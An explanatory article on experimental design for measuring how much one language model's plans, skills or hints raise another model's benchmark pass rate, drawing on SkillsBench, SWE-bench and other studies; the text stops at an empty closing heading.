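# Measuring how much one AI model's help raises another model's performance

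## What does it mean for one model to raise another's score?

Developers often run language models in pairs, with one model giving advice, hints, criticism or instructions and the other doing the work. To measure how much the help improves the second model's score, an experimenter runs that model on the same tasks with and without the help and compares the results.

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, made such a comparison on software repairs. They tested Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small coding model with 30 billion parameters, on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from public software projects. In one round the model received only the text of each issue and had to change the project's code to resolve it. In another round Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger commercial model from Anthropic, first looked through the code and wrote a short repair plan without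 changing anything. The small model then received the issue, the plan and an instruction to follow the plan. It resolved 214 issues (42.8%) alone and 289 (57.8%) with the plan.

### The parts of the measurement

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the *assistant* in this experiment, the model whose help is under evaluation. Qwen3-Coder-30B is the *reference model*, which receives the help and does the task. The reference model has to stay the same throughout, because swapping it could also change the score. The assistant and reference model are also called planner and coder, manager and worker, advisor and executor, or tutor and student. An *arm* is one condition of the experiment. Here the reference model has the plan in one arm and not in the other, and its score without the plan is the *unassisted baseline*.

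A task is a single problem with defined inputs and a criterion of success, and a grader is the logic that checks the result. Both definitions follow Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. On SWE-bench Verified, the grader runs the project's test suite. A repair passes if it fixes the failing tests without breaking any others; otherwise it fails, with no partial credit. This is *pass/fail grading*, and the *pass rate* is the share of attempts that pass. Coding papers often report "pass@1", the pass rate when the model has one attempt at each task.

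A model's output varies from run to run, so many experimenters run each task several times and average the results. They also need a rule for whether to count runs that don't finish. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026), for example, counts runs that hit a limit or end in an agent error as ordinary attempts, and discards a run only when the surrounding system failed.

The *harness* is the software around a model that gives it files, instructions and tools, such as the ability to open a file or run a command, and returns the results. A model that works through a harness over many steps is an agent. The choice of harness alone can change a score considerably. With no plan, Qwen3-Coder-30B resolved 42.8% of the issues in Claude Code, 46.0% in OpenCode and 35.4% in the minimal mini-swe-agent. An experimenter who ran the assisted arm in OpenCode and the unassisted arm in mini-swe-agent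 would see a gain of more than ten points even if the help had no effect.

*Uplift* is the difference between the arms:

uplift = pass rate with help − pass rate without help

For the repair plans, this gives 57.8 − 42.8 = 15.0 percentage points. The difference reflects everything that came with the plans, including the assistant's exploration of the code.

A *percentage point* is one hundredth of the full scale, so on 500 tasks it equals five tasks. A percentage change is relative to the starting score, so a rise of 15.0 points from 42.8% is an increase of 35%. Papers mix the two. Thangarajah and colleagues write "+15%" where they mean points. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, report relative changes. Their reference model Qwen3-4B, with four billion parameters, went from 24.57% to 50.10% on 175 programming problems when given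 plans from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, and their table lists this as +103.9%. That gain is 25.5 points, or 1.7 times the 15.0 points that Thangarajah and colleagues report, although +103.9% is about seven times +15%.

Uplift can also be negative. On the same 175 problems, Qwen3.8-27B scored 58.29% alone and 50.86% with plans from its predecessor, Qwen3.5-27B, a loss of 7.4 points. Models do not reliably ignore harmful advice. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) tested six pairings of a task with an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) and found that misleading instructions lowered the score in five.

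### Own score, pair score and uplift

Three quantities are easy to confuse. The assistant's own score is what it achieves doing the tasks itself. The pair's score is what the reference model achieves with the assistant's help. The uplift is the pair's score minus what the reference model achieves alone. In an invented example, a reference model passes 40% of a set of tasks alone, and three assistants then help it in turn.

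| Assistant | Own score | Score of the pair | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 45% | +5 |
| B | 71% | 58% | +18 |
| C | 63% | 54% | +14 |

Assistant A would top an ordinary ranking of models, but it is the worst of the three at helping this reference model. A's plans may rely on steps that the reference model cannot carry out, or leave out the detail that model was missing. Testing A alone would not reveal either problem.

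A model that solves more problems itself may not give more useful help. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 65.14% of the problems itself and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only 53.71%, yet Qwen3-4B did slightly better with V4-Pro's plans (42.67%) than with V4.1-Flash's (40.95%). This is weak evidence, because the gap is about three problems out of 175. GPT-5.6-Sol solved the most problems itself and also raised Qwen3-4B's score the most, which suggests that an assistant's own score gives some indication of how much it helps.

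*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) studied this question directly, using seven tasks drawn from real work and a panel of model judges instead of pass/fail tests. On five of the seven tasks, the model that performed best on its own was not the best helper.

The pair's score is also misleading because it includes what the reference model could already do. With plans from GPT-5.6-Sol, Qwen3.8-27B reached 71.05% and Qwen3-4B reached 50.10%. The pair with Qwen3.8-27B is the better choice for solving the most problems, but the plans added 12.8 points to Qwen3.8-27B's score and 25.5 points to Qwen3-4B's.

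*Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026) reports that, on 200 software issues, GPT-5-mini alone resolved 101 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone resolved 120. When Sonnet directed GPT-5-mini and reviewed its work, the pair resolved 124, an uplift of 11.5 percentage points over GPT-5-mini alone. The pair also resolved four more issues than Sonnet alone, but that difference is too small to show that the pair is better. For graphics-processor code, *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) found that plans from strong models improved weak models' performance but generally left it below the strong models' own level.

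### The forms that help can take

The simplest form of help is advice given before the reference model starts, such as a repair plan. Wang and colleagues asked their assistants for a short numbered plan that named the main data structures and operations in order, and they forbade code and pseudocode. If a plan contained the finished program, the reference model would only have to copy it, and the uplift would mostly reflect the assistant's own score.

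With advice on request, the reference model decides when to request help. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* works this way, returning a plan or a correction from a stronger model mid-task. A reference model that never requests advice gets none, so this arm tests the model's decisions about when to ask as well as the advice itself.

One model can help another by criticizing its draft. Liu tried a simple version in which GPT-5-mini worked freely, and Sonnet then read its changes and either approved them or sent back comments. This version scored 53%, compared with 51% for GPT-5-mini alone. Most of the 11.5-point gain in Liu's fuller set-up therefore depended on Sonnet's work before the draft, when it told GPT-5-mini which parts of the code to inspect and wrote a plan from the reports.

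A tutor's hints are similar to criticism. In *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025), a large model gave a smaller one up to five hints on a math problem and stopped as soon as the smaller model answered correctly. The experiment therefore cannot show whether another hint would have turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

A *skill* is a folder of written instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent can load while it works. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the agent at first sees only each skill's name and a short description. It opens the main file if the skill looks relevant, and any further files if it needs them. Unlike a plan for one bug, a skill covers a class of tasks, such as filling in PDF forms, and its author finishes it before the agent starts any particular task.

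*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks, varying only whether the agent had access to them. Averaged over 18 combinations of model and harness, the pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them. People curated these skills, so the 16.6-point gain indicates what good written instructions can add, but is only weak evidence about instructions written by an assistant model. The average also needs some caution, because *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) audited the benchmark's code and found problems with the grading or definition of three tasks whose average gain was 74.6 points.

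Retraining the reference model is a different intervention from giving it advice in a prompt, even when the gain is similar. Thangarajah and colleagues also retrained Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful runs by another model, each with a plan and the repair that followed it. Without a plan in its prompt, the retrained model resolved 52.8% of the issues, ten points more than before. But retraining changed the weights, so the baseline and the later test measured different models, and the gain persists without further help. Advice in a prompt leaves the weights unchanged and has to be supplied each time.

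*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) describes three practical advantages of written advice. The advice works with closed models whose weights a developer cannot alter, people can read it, and the same text can be given to a different reference model. However, the model has to read more and do more work on every call. In the paper's test on financial questions, the advised agent cost 23% more per query than the same agent without advice.

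Training the *assistant* does not raise the same difficulty. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) describes training a small model to write better advice, using the advised model's results as the reward. The advised model does not change, so uplift still means the same thing.

### Who needs the number

Developers who pair a cheap model with an expensive one want to know whether the expensive one is worth its price. Providers charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word. In Liu's experiment, Sonnet alone used about 30,000 tokens per issue, while the pair used about 6,600 Sonnet tokens and about 60,000 tokens from the cheaper GPT-5-mini. Developers need to weigh the pair's cost against the uplift. If GPT-5-mini had resolved 60% of the issues alone, there would have been little reason to pay for a manager. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) recommends that developers test the cheap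 model alone, the pair, and the expensive model alone.

Some safety researchers are interested in the opposite pairing, in which a weaker model assists a stronger one. If AI systems become more capable than the people who supervise them, those people may want weaker models that they trust more to check the stronger models' work. It is an open question whether this help would raise the stronger model's score, and it may well lower it. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 65.71% alone and 60.00% with plans from the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although providing plans is different from checking work. A check can also be useful without any uplift, for example when it alerts a person to a faulty answer, because only errors that the reference model goes on to correct count toward uplift.

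Evaluators' third use for the number is to get a quick first estimate of how much a model might help people, whether an office worker writing a report or a novice attempting something dangerous. Studies with human participants take a great deal of time and effort, and *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) gives this as the reason model agents are increasingly used instead. A reference model can attempt the same task many times, with and without help, starting each attempt with no memory of the earlier ones.

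How well the helped model stands in for a person is much less certain. *UserProxyBench* (2026), a test of models that play the part of users, warns that even a simulated user with a high score may underrepresent real users, their dialects and their accessibility needs. People may also lose the benefit of AI help when a session ends. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants did better while they had AI help but showed no reliable advantage once it was gone. An evaluator can reasonably use uplift between models to decide which assistants to test with people first.

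## How is a controlled comparison set up?

Uplift compares two results for the same task: the one the reference model gets with help and the one it gets without. Statisticians call these *potential outcomes*. For task i, Y_i(1) is the result with help and Y_i(0) is the result without it. Under pass/fail grading, a result is worth 1 if the model passes and 0 if it fails. The difference Y_i(1) − Y_i(0) is then +1 if help turns a failure into a pass, −1 if it turns a pass into a failure, and 0 if the result stays the same. The uplift over n tasks is the mean of these differences:

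uplift = (1/n) × Σ [Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)]

where Σ means the sum over all n tasks. Subtracting one pass rate from the other gives the same number, but the task-by-task version also shows which tasks the help changed and in which direction.

### Running the same task twice

Researchers who measure how much AI helps people can use the same definition, but they can rarely test the same person both with and without help. Someone who has solved a problem with help remembers the solution, so a second attempt without help partly tests memory. Researchers therefore usually assign people at random to work with or without help, then compare the group averages. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 experts who have experience with such studies. The median study had 110 participants, and one expert pointed out that testing another model means recruiting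 a new group of people.

A language model can attempt every task both with and without help. Each attempt runs in a fresh session that keeps nothing from earlier ones, so the helped attempt cannot affect the unhelped one. Comparing the model with itself on the same task removes the differences in skill that complicate studies of people. Some harnesses do save notes or files between sessions, and the experimenter has to switch that off.

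Because results vary from run to run, Y_i(1) and Y_i(0) are better understood as chances of passing, which the experimenter estimates by averaging several runs. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the experimenters collected 767 cases in which a model had made a particular type of error. They kept the valid steps before the error and had the model continue from there four times under each of three conditions. The four results give a success rate for each case and condition, and the average difference in success rate between two conditions estimates the effect of the assistance.

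All 767 of those cases began as failed attempts. The average therefore measures how well assistance helps a model recover from that type of error, but doesn't measure how often the same assistance would spoil an attempt that was going well. To measure uplift on ordinary work, an experimenter also has to include tasks that the reference model can already do.

### Freezing the set-up

Consistent practices for evaluating models are only beginning to emerge, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. NAAIMES, an international network of nine countries and the European Union, gives more detailed advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). That document does not cover studies of human uplift, but much of its advice applies to experiments with an assisted model.

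NAAIMES advises evaluators to decide what they want to find out before they build or run anything. For uplift, that means naming the assistant, the reference model, the form of help and the kind of task. The next step is to hold everything else constant: the exact version of both models, the prompts, the tools, the harness, and the limits on time and tokens. BenchFlow's *SkillsBench v1.1*, the public release of the SkillsBench tasks, shows how little should differ between the arms of the comparison. Each arm's command specifies an agent, a model and a set of tasks, and only the options that turn the skills on or off change.

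The model version is the hardest part to hold fixed, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Researchers can then end up comparing two different models without knowing it. Some experts suggested that providers guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study. With an open-weight model, the experimenter can keep a copy of the weights.

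The baseline also needs a fair prompt. NAAIMES warns that a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model can do. If an experimenter spends a week improving the instructions for the assisted arm and leaves the other arm with a first draft, the measured uplift will include the effect of that extra work. One solution is to tune the prompts for both arms with equal effort on separate practice tasks, then keep them fixed.

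### Choosing the tasks and the grader

Both arms should have the same goals, inputs and required outputs. *NIBench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse brain scans, follows this rule. Each agent attempts its 56 workflow tasks with and without a protocol that specifies the tools, processing steps and parameter settings. Twelve of the tasks contain faulty inputs, such as corrupted images. Such tasks are useful in an uplift experiment because a plan that works well on clean data may lead a model to continue when it should stop.

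Using tasks of mixed difficulty leaves room for help to improve or worsen the results. Help cannot improve the result on a task the reference model always passes, or worsen it on a task the model always fails.

An automatic grader lets the experimenter score thousands of runs in the same way. NAAIMES says that the scoring criteria and graders should be the same for all the outputs being compared, and that evaluators should check automatic scores against human judgments on a representative sample. When the grader is itself a language model, the experimenter should also hide which arm an answer came from, because the grader might otherwise favour an answer for having used an expert model's plan. A test program that only checks the output does not have this problem.

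### Deciding what the assistant sees and sends

The experimenter has to decide what the assistant can see and keep to that decision, because an assistant that sees only the task description gives a different kind of help from one that can read the project's files or the reference model's draft. The experimenter also has to set and keep to rules for how many messages the assistant may send, how long they may be, when it may send them, and whether they may contain finished code or a final answer.

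The rule for ending the conversation can change the result. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* ended each tutoring exchange at the student's first correct answer, which took about two hints in most languages. Applying that rule requires knowing the correct answer, so the student can infer from each new hint that its last answer was wrong. A student working alone doesn't get this information. To measure the effect of the hints themselves, an experimenter could fix the number of hints in advance or let the tutor decide when to stop without seeing the answer key.

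If the assistant can choose when to speak, the experimenter should record each intervention. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) simulates a teacher and a student, and measures how often and when the teaching model intervenes. It also measures whether the intervention helps with the current problem and with related problems later. The interventions tended to be so specific to one problem that they limited what the student could apply to the next. Uplift on the current task doesn't measure this effect, so an experimenter who wants to measure lasting benefit has to add new tasks on which the student gets no further help.

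### Running the two arms

Paskov and colleagues describe how the arms of a human study can mix when participants with AI access share what they learned with the control group, or when members of the control group use AI themselves. Model runs can mix in similar ways through software. If the assisted run leaves a repair plan in a folder that the unassisted run can open, the baseline is no longer unassisted. Starting every run in a new *container*, a sealed software environment with its own files, prevents this. The assistant also needs a fresh session for each task, unless learning from earlier tasks is part of the help under study.

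The order of the runs matters because a provider may update a model without announcing it. Suppose an update on Wednesday raises the reference model's pass rate by 6 percentage points, with or without help. An experimenter who ran the unassisted arm on Monday and the assisted arm on Thursday would wrongly count those 6 points as uplift. To avoid this, the experimenter can *interleave* the runs, doing both arms of each task close together and in random order before starting the next task. The update then affects both arms about equally, so most of the 6 points cancel. As Paskov and colleagues note, such an experiment no longer measures the effect of a single fixed model, but the comparison between the arms can still be valid.

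Repeating each run shows how much the result varies. Running each of 200 tasks three times in each of two arms takes 1,200 runs. Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it favours its most likely next token, reduces the variation but does not reliably remove it. Experimenters usually average the repeats within each task first and then average across tasks, so that a task with three completed runs does not count for more than a task with two.

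### Fixing the analysis in advance

*Preregistration* means writing down a study's plan before the results exist. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for preregistering and reporting AI evaluations. For an uplift experiment, the plan should cover at least the main score, the number of repeats, the reasons for excluding a task and how to treat unfinished runs.

Excluding runs that time out can produce an apparent uplift when there is none. Suppose each arm has 100 runs. Without help, the model passes 50 and fails 50. With help, it passes 50, fails 30 and runs out of time on 20, because it has more to read and more steps to follow. If the experimenter counts the timeouts as failures, the pass rate is 50% in both arms and the uplift is zero. If the experimenter excludes them, the assisted arm has 50 passes in 80 runs, or 62.5%, and the uplift appears to be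 12.5 percentage points.

SkillsBench has used both rules. Li and colleagues count a timeout as a failure if no completed replacement run is available, while BenchFlow excludes timeouts from the official leaderboard scores. Few of the paper's runs timed out in either arm, so the choice probably made little difference to its results, but it could matter a great deal for slower models or tighter time limits.

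The plan should also count every run in the arm it was assigned to. If a reference model received advice and did not use it, the run still belongs to the assisted arm. Discarding such runs would leave the assisted arm with only the tasks on which the model used the advice, which may be harder or easier than the baseline tasks.

### An example with 200 tasks

In this invented experiment, a reference model attempts 200 tasks once in each arm.

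| | Passed without help | Failed without help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed with help | 80 | 35 | 115 |
| Failed with help | 15 | 70 | 85 |
| Total | 95 | 105 | 200 |

The baseline score is 95/200 (47.5%) and the assisted score is 115/200 (57.5%), so the uplift is 10 percentage points. The model passed 80 of the tasks in both arms and failed 70 in both, so the uplift comes entirely from the other 50.

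The *help rate* is the share of tasks on which the assisted result is better, here 35/200, or 17.5%. The *harm rate* is the share on which it is worse, 15/200, or 7.5%. With pass/fail results, the uplift is the help rate minus the harm rate.

Reporting both rates helps because very different assistants can have the same uplift. On 200 tasks, an assistant that rescues 20 and spoils none adds 10 points, and so does one that rescues 60 and spoils 40. The first is safe to use on every task, but a developer using the second has good reason to find out when its help does damage. In the table, a developer who knew in advance when to use the help would pass 130 of the 200 tasks, or 65%. That is too optimistic a target, because picking the better of two runs also benefits from luck.

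Chance inflates both the help rate and the harm rate. Suppose that on 40 of the 200 tasks, the model passes half the time with or without help. On average, it will pass 10 of them only with help and another 10 only without it. Chance would then account for 10 of the 35 apparent rescues and 10 of the 15 apparent losses. The two errors cancel in the uplift, but they make the assistant look more erratic than it is. Repeated runs help to separate these tasks from the ones where help made a real difference.

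### SkillsBench as a full example

SkillsBench, by Li and colleagues, documents such a design in detail. Each of the 18 combinations of model and harness attempted the 87 tasks three times in each arm, for a total of 9,396 runs. Each run used a new container, which the software deleted afterwards. In both arms the agent received the same instruction, data and resource limits, and deterministic test scripts checked the result. The instructions did not specify which skills to use, so the same text could serve both arms.

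The average uplift of 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%, includes partial credit for some runs. Counting only fully solved runs gives almost the same uplift, from 31.3% to 47.7%.

All 18 combinations improved. The smallest gain was 4.1 points, for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and the largest was 25.7, for GLM 5.1, both in the OpenHands harness. The gain also depended on the harness. With the same skills, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands.

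In one task, agents had to find flood risks in river data. Without skills, they improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that gave the standard method for estimating flood frequency and the software functions to call, they passed 68.5% of the time. On 13 of the 87 tasks, the average score fell. The largest falls were 7.4 points, or about four of the 54 runs in each arm, so chance may explain part of them. When Li and colleagues read through such runs, they found skills that led agents to use needlessly heavy procedures, replaced a better approach, or relied on software that the agents could not debug.

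The benchmark's design favours a large uplift. Contributors proposed 400 tasks, and the accepted ones had to be significantly easier with skills than without. The skills were also better than most, averaging 10.1 out of 12 on a quality scale, against 6.2 for skills in general circulation. The 16.6-point uplift was therefore measured using good skills on tasks that call for them, and a developer who adds an average skill to an average job would probably gain less.

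SkillsBench offers a method for measuring uplift, but little evidence about help written by an AI model, because people curated the skills in its main arm. Li and colleagues tested skills written by the models themselves only in a smaller side experiment. An experimenter could measure an assistant's uplift directly by replacing the curated skills with the assistant's instructions and keeping the rest of the design.

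Repeating the experiment can still give a different result. Vals AI, which publishes benchmark results, reran the tasks of Li and colleagues with one locked version of OpenHands and three trials per arm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 21.2 points from skills in the rerun, compared with 13.6 in the original. Its scores with skills were similar, at 49.1% in the rerun and 47.2% in the original. Most of the difference came from its scores without skills, which were about 28% in the rerun and 33.5% in the original.

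## What should the assisted model be compared with?

An uplift of 15 points shows that the reference model did better with help, but not why. The two arms usually differ in several ways. In the assisted arm, a second model has worked on the task, the prompt is longer, and the reference model may have spent more effort on its answer. Adding arms can show which of these differences mattered.

In this invented example, the assisted model passes 55 of 100 tasks.

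| Comparison arm | Tasks passed | Gap to the assisted 55 | A gain over this arm rules out that... | It leaves open whether... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 40 | +15 | the reference model would have done as well anyway | the advice, the longer prompt or the extra computation made the difference |
| Placebo assistance | 41 | +14 | any text of that length and form would have worked | more computation would have worked too |
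| No help, equal computation | 46 | +9 | more work on the task would have been enough | the reference model could have written the help itself |
| Self-assistance | 47 | +8 | the reference model could have written equally good help | another assistant would do as well |
| Another assistant's help | not tested | | any capable assistant would do | either assistant is worth its cost |
| Assistant alone | 62 | −7 | the assistant would do as well without the reference model | the advice itself was any good |

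The raw uplift is 15 points, but the reference model gains 7 of those by writing a plan for itself, so only 8 are specific to the assistant. Adding the gaps together would count some gains twice, because the self-assistance arm also has a longer prompt and uses extra computation. That arm scores only one point higher than the equal-computation arm, so writing a plan helped barely more than spending the same computation on working longer.

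### Equal computation

Models often do better with more time or more attempts, even without help. To measure how much of an uplift comes from this, the experimenter adds up the computation used in the assisted arm, including the assistant's, and lets the reference model use the same amount alone. The reference model can reason for longer, revise its work or make several attempts. If it makes several, the experimenter needs a rule for choosing the final answer, such as taking the most common one. Using the answer key to pick a correct attempt would make the baseline unfairly strong, because a real user has no answer key.

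*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) shows how misleading a result can be without an arm in which the model solves the problem again unaided. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, received a competition mathematics problem together with four earlier solutions, and had to give its own answer. When all four solutions were wrong, it answered correctly 15.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% when it solved the problem again without seeing them. The wrong solutions therefore lowered its accuracy by about 12 points. Without that comparison, 15.5% would look like a success, because copying any of the four solutions would have scored zero.

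When at least two of the four solutions were correct, showing them to the model raised its score from 59.7% to 88.7%. Taking the most common of the four answers scored 96.0% without running the model again, although the difference from 88.7% could be chance. The experiment covered only 60 problems, and the measured loss from wrong solutions depends on about 20 problems where the two arms differed.

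Both arms had the same limit of 16,384 output tokens but used different amounts of computation. With four wrong solutions in its prompt, the model read about 18,700 tokens and wrote about 1,700, and a typical run took 14 seconds. Without them, it read about 200 tokens and wrote about 8,300, and a typical run took 56 seconds. The longer reasoning may explain part of the unassisted model's advantage. Experimenters should therefore report how much computation each arm used as well as its token limit.

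The size of a matched budget also depends on the unit. Suppose a reference model writes 8,000 tokens per task and the assistant adds a plan of 2,000 tokens. Matching by tokens gives the unassisted model 10,000 tokens. If the assistant is a larger model that needs ten times as much computation per token, matching by computation gives the unassisted model 28,000. If a run of the reference model costs 10 cents and the plan costs 30, matching by cost pays for four complete unassisted runs. Cost is the natural unit for a developer choosing what to buy, but computation is better for finding out whether the advice helped in a way that extra work by the unassisted model could not.

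### Teams of models against a single model

Much of the evidence on matched budgets comes from research on teams of cooperating models. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four team designs on six benchmarks. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 63.1%, against 34.9% for the single agent. On a planning task in Minecraft, a team whose members worked independently scored 17.0%, against 56.8% for the single agent. The paper reports these results as relative changes of +80.8% and −70.0%, which correspond to a gain of 28.2 percentage points and a loss of 39.8.

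Kim and colleagues gave the team and the single agent the same maximum number of steps, so each team member had fewer steps than the single agent. But Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that the single agent took 7.2 turns on average and the coordinated team took 27.7. Some of the team's gain on financial analysis may therefore come from doing more work.

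In their own experiment, Yang and Shi enforced a token limit. The agents handled requests from a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. Each team had a coordinator, an agent that operated the database and a policy adviser, all built from the same model as the single agent. A shared counter covered every token the team wrote, including hidden reasoning. It excluded the tokens the team read, because in a pilot the single agent read 57 tokens for each one it wrote, and counting them would mostly have penalized the team for rereading the same text.

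Yang and Shi gave the team a generous token limit. For each combination of model and type of business, it was four times the number of tokens that was enough for three quarters of the single agent's conversations. The team still scored an average of 28 points lower than the single agent (95% confidence interval: 12 to 44 points lower). In three combinations, they also ran the team without a limit. At best, it matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

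A flaw in the design probably made the teams look worse. The coordinator could not see the list of database commands, and when it ordered a change to the database, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. A fix raised this to 13 of 18 orders in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with the fix. The result is therefore good evidence against this team but weaker evidence against teams in general.

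Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, also found that a single agent matched or beat teams with the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require combining several facts. They explain this with the data processing inequality, a result from information theory: a message based on some information can lose part of it but cannot add to it. A single agent that makes full use of its prompt should therefore need fewer tokens than a team whose members pass messages. Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when the single agent makes poor use of its prompt or when the teams use more tokens.

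Comparisons by cost support the same conclusion. Yang and Shi report that, in a study by Jwalapuram and colleagues, automatically designed teams mostly did worse than a single model that made five attempts and took the most common answer, even though the teams cost up to ten times as much.

These results show that an unassisted baseline with a small budget is often too easy to beat, but they do not rule out a large uplift from a different assistant. Every member of Yang and Shi's teams was the same model, so the experiment tested whether dividing up the work helps. An assistant that knows things the reference model does not can contribute what more reasoning would not produce. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes a general choice between using a fixed budget to make one agent stronger and using it to run several. If the reference model improves quickly with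 extra computation, making it stronger is attractive, and the raw uplift will make the assistant look more useful than it is.

### Placebo assistance

A longer prompt can change a model's behaviour whatever the prompt contains. To measure this effect, an experimenter can give the reference model a placebo, which is text with the same length and form as the real help but no useful content.

*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) used a placebo to test help that one model wrote for others. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four skills, for cleaning data, querying databases, statistical analysis and reporting. Nine model configurations from three companies then attempted 56 tasks with and without them, three times each. In the placebo arm, the models received a skill about setting up office supplies that had the same layout as the real skill and was within 1% of its length.

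The models passed 68.3% of the tasks without a skill, 67.5% with the real skill and 66.9% with the placebo. The skills made the prompts about four and a half times as long, so without the placebo arm, one might suspect that the advice was useful but the longer prompt cancelled out the benefit. The real skill beat the placebo by only 0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.2 to +3.4, so any benefit from the advice was probably small.

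Huang did not include a *positive control*, which here would be a skill known to be good, such as one written by an expert. We therefore can't tell whether a benefit from better help would have shown up on these tasks. Farmanfarmaian did include a positive control, a task whose answer was the sum of two numbers, each of which appeared in a different wrong solution. The model scored 76.7% when it saw the solutions and zero when it did not, so the method could detect useful help.

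*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used placebo explanations in a test of two models acting as judges. The judges were right in 45.0% of cases without an explanation, 45.8% with a placebo and 47.9% with a real explanation. Real explanations therefore raised accuracy by 2.9 points compared with no explanation, but by only 2.1 points compared with the placebo. Each arm had 240 judgments or fewer, so all the differences could be due to chance.

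A placebo can also do harm. Farmanfarmaian replaced the four wrong solutions with solutions to other problems, matched for length. The model scored 16.4 points lower with this placebo than on a fresh attempt, and more than half of its wrong answers repeated an answer from the irrelevant solutions. With wrong solutions to the right problem, the model scored 4.5 points higher than with the placebo, a difference that could be due to chance, but still about 12 points lower than on a fresh attempt. An experimenter who reported only the comparison with the placebo could have presented harmful text as mildly helpful. Experimenters should therefore use a placebo arm alongside the unassisted baseline, rather than in place of it.

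Different placebos test different explanations. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why small models repeat a command after the prompt shows it failing. In one control, the prompt showed a different command failing, with its own error message, and most of the effect disappeared. In another, the experimenters padded a neutral message to the length of the error message, and the models still tended to repeat the command. The models therefore repeated the command mostly because it was in the prompt, not because of the message's length.

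SkillsBench does not compare its curated skills with a placebo, such as irrelevant text of the same length. Li and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain could come from the longer context, and they recommend that future experiments include this comparison.

### Self-assistance

In a self-assistance arm, the reference model writes the help in one session and uses it in another. The experimenter should give the reference model the same instructions, files and length limit as the assistant. Otherwise the gap between the two arms might exist only because the assistant had access to more of the project.

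Li and colleagues tested self-assistance on three combinations of harness and model. In the first session, an agent read the task, looked around its environment and wrote one or more skills using Anthropic's skill-writing guide. The researchers told it not to solve the task. An agent with no memory of that session then attempted the task with only the self-written skills available.

| Arm | Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI |
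|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 43.0% | 46.8% | 36.0% |
| Self-written skills | 34.9% (−8.1) | 35.5% (−11.3) | 24.5% (−11.5) |
| Curated skills | 61.2% (+18.2) | 66.5% (+19.7) | 60.8% (+24.8) |

All three models did worse with their own skills than with none. Between three and eight of the 261 planned runs are missing for each combination, too few to explain losses of this size.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues read through a few runs with especially large differences between the arms. In Codex and Gemini CLI, 10 of the 12 runs they audited showed no sign that the agent had opened or noticed the self-written skills. In Claude Code, both sessions shared the resources of a single run, so writing the skills could use up effort needed for the task. On one task, the first agent produced a correct file but saved it in a temporary folder because its instructions forbade it to solve the task.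 The run ended before the agent had finished writing the skill.

Some of the skills that agents did use contained confident mistakes. In a task about a scanned object, the self-written skill stated that the measurements were in millimetres. The second agent followed it without checking and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill for the same task included a warning against that assumption. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the grader to accept the millimetre reading as well, so this example is weaker evidence against self-written skills than it first appears.

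The losses therefore reflect the quality of the skills, problems in delivering them, and the budget used to write them, so they do not show that models write useless advice. An experimenter could separate these effects by putting the self-written text directly into the prompt and giving the writing session its own budget.

A weak self-assistance arm can also exaggerate the assistant's contribution. In Claude Code, scores with curated skills were 18.2 points higher than with no skills and 26.3 points higher than with self-written skills. Reporting 26.3 points as the contribution of the curated skills would be misleading, because a developer could get the higher baseline by giving the model no skills at all. Subtracting the self-assistance score made sense in the invented example because it was the highest among the arms that did not use the assistant. When self-assistance scores below the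 unassisted or equal-computation arm, the experimenter should instead subtract the highest score among these arms.

### MetaKernelBench

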